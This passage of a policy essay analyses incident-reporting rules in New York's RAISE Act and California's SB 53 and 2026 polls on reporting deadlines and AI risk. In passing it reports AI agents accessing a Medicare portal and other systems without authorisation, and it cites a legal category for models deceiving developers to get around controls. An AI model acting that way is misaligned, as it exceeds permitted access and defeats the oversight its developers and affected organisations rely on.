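Lawmakers who want developers to report accidents have to define them first. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under New York's RAISE Act:

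- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the three incidents in the table, so most of these categories would not apply. The deception category might, but the Hugging Face and Anthropic intrusions began during tests, and a developer could argue that the exception for evaluations covers them. The RAISE Act might therefore not have required a report on any of the three incidents, even if it had been in force.

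An earlier version of the Act was broader. The New York State Senate's summary of that version says companies would have to disclose the theft of a dangerous model, or a model "behaving in a dangerous way", and does not mention death or injury. California's legislators similarly narrowed SB 53, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

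Narrower definitions tend to leave out near misses, in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not. People can learn the same lessons from near misses as from accidents, without the casualties. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, health care and nuclear power. But AI agents make many small mistakes, and officials who receive thousands of reports may overlook an important one. Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about near misses.

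Experts also disagree about how serious accidents are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rate the same ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was a small pilot, and some of the incident reports were incomplete. But a developer deciding whether its own accident was serious enough to report faces the same difficulty, and also has an incentive to decide that it wasn't.

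### Whom to tell, and how soon

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. An earlier version of the bill had the same 15-day deadline, but the Attorney General would have run the reporting system, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York allows 72 hours, or 24 hours when the danger is imminent.

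If both laws had covered the Medicare access, OpenAI's report would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline by at least a week. It might have met California's 15-day deadline, depending on when in August the company found out about the access.

Under both laws, developers report to officials rather than directly to the public. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists expanded access to these reports among the RAISE Act's protections that go beyond California's law. Officials can warn other developers, and the organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know at once so it can look for damage. Most other people could wait longer, but they may want the information before the developer releases its next model.

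A list of past accidents in the system card would serve that purpose. The state laws require developers to publish transparency reports before or at release, but these reports focus on risk assessments, and the laws do not seem to require such a list. A list would also need a rule for recent accidents that the developer knows about but has not yet reported. If OpenAI had published a list on August 31 with only the accidents it had already reported, the list would have omitted the Medicare access, even though the company knew about it.

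### A poll on two deadlines

The Massachusetts poll is apparently the only one to cover deadlines for reporting AI safety problems. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026) describes the survey of 1,264 registered voters, conducted by phone, text and online from June 23 to July 1, 2026. Respondents rated nine rules from proposed state legislation, and the table shows their answers on five.

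| AI companies would have to | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report an urgent safety problem within 24 hours | 79% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems | 74% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 70% | 15% | 7% | 8% |
| Tell the state Attorney General about serious safety problems within 15 days of finding them | 68% | 18% | 7% | 7% |
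| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | 56% | 21% | 11% | 12% |

Anthropic sponsored the poll and has an interest in the result. According to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026), the poll came out three days before the state Senate was due to debate a bill with AI safety rules. In the same article, an Anthropic representative argued for state legislation. The two deadline items are plainly worded, but neither mentions a drawback, such as false alarms or the risk of alerting attackers to a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

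Strong support was 11 points higher for the 24-hour rule than for the 15-day rule. The published margin of error of 3.7 points implies a design effect of about 1.8, so the sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of 700 people. If 20% of respondents strongly supported only one of the two rules, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

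In the questionnaire published by MassINC Polling Group, the 24-hour rule applied only "if people could soon be killed or seriously hurt", while the 15-day rule covered any serious problem. Respondents never chose between deadlines for the same accident, so the poll doesn't show that people prefer a 24-hour deadline to a 15-day one. Those who wanted faster notice of a more dangerous problem were agreeing with the reasoning behind the law. Researchers could test the preference with a split-sample experiment that describes one accident to everyone and randomly varies the deadline between 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days.

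Both items also refer to a "safety problem", which is broader than an accident. A flaw that a company finds in testing is a safety problem even if it has never hurt anyone, so some of the 86% who supported the 15-day rule may have been thinking of something closer to a test result. The 24-hour wording partly covers near misses, because it applies before anyone is hurt.

The poll gives little reason to rank accident notice above other disclosures. Requiring companies to publicly explain how they handle major risks had 86% support, the same as the 15-day rule, and requiring them to publicly explain major changes to their safety plans had 85%. Verasight's two leading proposals were impossible to separate for the same reason, because support for both was high and nearly equal.

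Support for the whole package was lower, at 75%, with 13% opposed. At least 15% of voters must therefore have supported the 24-hour rule without supporting the package. (GBH gives average support for the nine rules as 56%, but that can't be total support, since even the fines had 77%. It matches the share who strongly supported the fines.)

Polls on entire laws are therefore a poor guide to opinion on incident reporting. Empire Report's *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul's Approval Surges* gives a high figure for the RAISE Act, but respondents could have been thinking of its safety plans, its penalties or its reporting deadlines. The AI Policy Institute's polls on SB 1047, the earlier California bill, have the same problem.

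The Massachusetts results also cannot be a reaction to the summer's news, because voters wanted prompt notice before they had heard of any of these incidents. When the poll began, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had accessed the Medicare portal, and the Hugging Face intrusion had not happened.

### National polls from August to October

None of the main national polls after the incidents has published a result on notice of accidents. Just Capital's August survey, *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, came closest to the subject of model releases. In it, 72% favoured pausing or slowing AI development on the understanding that each model release would be evaluated more carefully. Some 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models.

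Supporters of a pause also named the concern they most wanted addressed. The most common concern was data privacy and security (21%), followed by safety, loss of control or harm from AI (20%), while 23% named nothing specific. So a month after the news from Hugging Face, only a fifth of these supporters named the kind of risk the incident had exposed as their main concern, though some of those who chose data privacy and security may also have been thinking of the incident.

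Two polls in October covered the pace of AI and its effect on society. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on the Associated Press-NORC poll, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on the poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The table gives one result from each of the main polls.

| Date in 2026 | Poll | Question | Result |
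|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | Just Capital, 1,000 adults | Pausing or slowing AI development so that each release gets a more careful evaluation | 72% in favour |
| September 16–18 | CBS News, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| September 17–20 | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
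| September 24–27 | Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Published October 8 | AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| October | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The 86% in the Quinnipiac University Poll is the highest figure in the table, and the question behind it is the closest to a safety rule for developers. The question mentions slower development but not how much slower, and it doesn't define "independent". Some respondents may have imagined that outsiders would write the standards, and others that outsiders would check whether companies met them. A company could meet either kind of standard without telling anyone about an accident.

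The table does not show a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. Quinnipiac also offered four options on the pace of development, and 77% chose either stopping or slowing it. A week earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found 55% in favour of slowing down. The 22-point gap does not mean opinion shifted that much in a week, since 32% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 81% thought slowing down would be good.

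The same adjustment does not reconcile two polls on AI's effect on society that Ipsos worked on a few weeks apart. In the September Reuters poll, 39% of respondents saw a negative effect and 11% a positive one. In the October ABC and Washington Post poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Among people who took a side, the negative share was 78% in the Reuters poll and 58% in the ABC and Washington Post poll.

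If opinion was stable and the two questions measured much the same thing, most of the people who took no side in September would have leaned towards "good" when pressed, with 31 of those 50 points going to "good" and 18 to "bad". People without a firm opinion do not necessarily divide like everyone else, so calculations that leave them out, including the ones used earlier for safety rules, can be very inaccurate.

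Even after a summer of incidents involving agents, 52% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about agents. The incidents may have drawn more attention to hacking. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for job losses or human extinction. But cyberattacks had already topped Verasight's list of worries in June, before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

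### Little sign of a shift

A pollster can detect a change in opinion only by asking the same question before and after, as Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both did. The margins below assume that each pollster's earlier poll was about as precise as its September one.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 | Change | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% | +3 | about 4 |
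| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% | −2 | about 5 |
| Respondent would oppose a new data centre in the community (Quinnipiac) | 65% in March | 72% | +7 | about 5 |

For two independent polls with margins of 3 points each, the margin on the change is:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

The Reuters/Ipsos result is consistent with a change of anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Each poll would need about 5,000 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point rise. The Straits Times correctly describes the 39% as the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but this is weak evidence of a rise because one reading in any series has to be the highest.

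August was also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the July events, because the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's disclosure were already public and could have affected the 36%. At best, comparing August with September shows the effect of later news, including OpenAI's report to the Australian government.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a better test, because March came before all of the incidents. The figure did not rise after March. The larger change happened earlier. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the March figure was already 11 points higher than in April 2025.

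Only the change on data centres is larger than its margin of error in the table, and that question has the least to do with rogue agents. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) links the opposition to data centres with rising electricity prices. People may also have come to dislike AI companies generally and expressed this when asked about data centres, but the incidents would more easily explain a rise on the question about harm.

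YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll conducted from September 18 to 21. This gap does not by itself show the rise in concern that the headline describes, but it suggests that a national average could hide a change within one party.

The incidents could have alarmed people without changing Quinnipiac's number, because an intrusion at a software company has little effect on most people's daily lives. Support for safety rules was also already high, so it had little room to grow. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly, and in a Fox News poll that December, about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach.

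### Separating an incident from everything else

Even a clear rise after July would not show that the incidents had caused it, because respondents could also have been reacting to other AI news from the same weeks. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Candidates were also campaigning on AI before the midterm elections.

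A comparison of before and after also assumes that opinion would otherwise have stayed the same. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose by about a point a month between April 2025 and March 2026. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached about 61% by late September, but it was 53%. Using the trend as the forecast and treating the incidents as the only change would imply that the hacking of Hugging Face lowered the share by 8 points, which seems implausible.

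Another problem is that pollsters often write new questions in response to events, so they have no earlier answers for comparison. Quinnipiac introduced its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The widespread concern it found about a threat to human survival may reflect those warnings, or people may have felt much the same in the spring.

Interviewing the same people again removes the error caused by changes in the sample between polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed its panel in February and March and again in June and July. If some of the summer interviews took place after Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, researchers could compare those responses with the ones given before it.

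Suppose that, since the winter, the share worried about AI had risen by 2 points among people interviewed before the announcement and by 6 points among those interviewed after it. The extra 4 points would be an estimate of the announcement's effect. But with about 620 people in each group and the panel's design effect of 1.67, its margin of error would be roughly 7 points if a quarter of each group had changed their answers. Late respondents may also differ from prompt ones, for example by following the news less closely.

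An experiment would more cleanly answer the narrower question of how reading about one incident changes people's views on reporting. Researchers could randomly choose half of a sample to read a short, accurate account of the Medicare access, including the dates, and then ask everyone how soon a developer should report such an event. This would miss the effect on people who had already heard the news. Any difference between the halves might also fade within weeks, so the researchers should ask again later.

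MassINC could also repeat its two deadline questions in Massachusetts. Total support for the 24-hour rule is already 90% and has little room to rise, so strong support for the 15-day rule, at 68%, would be more informative. With another sample of the same size, a rise of more than about 5 points would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. It would suggest that voters had become keener on prompt notice since June, but the incidents would be only one of several possible reasons.
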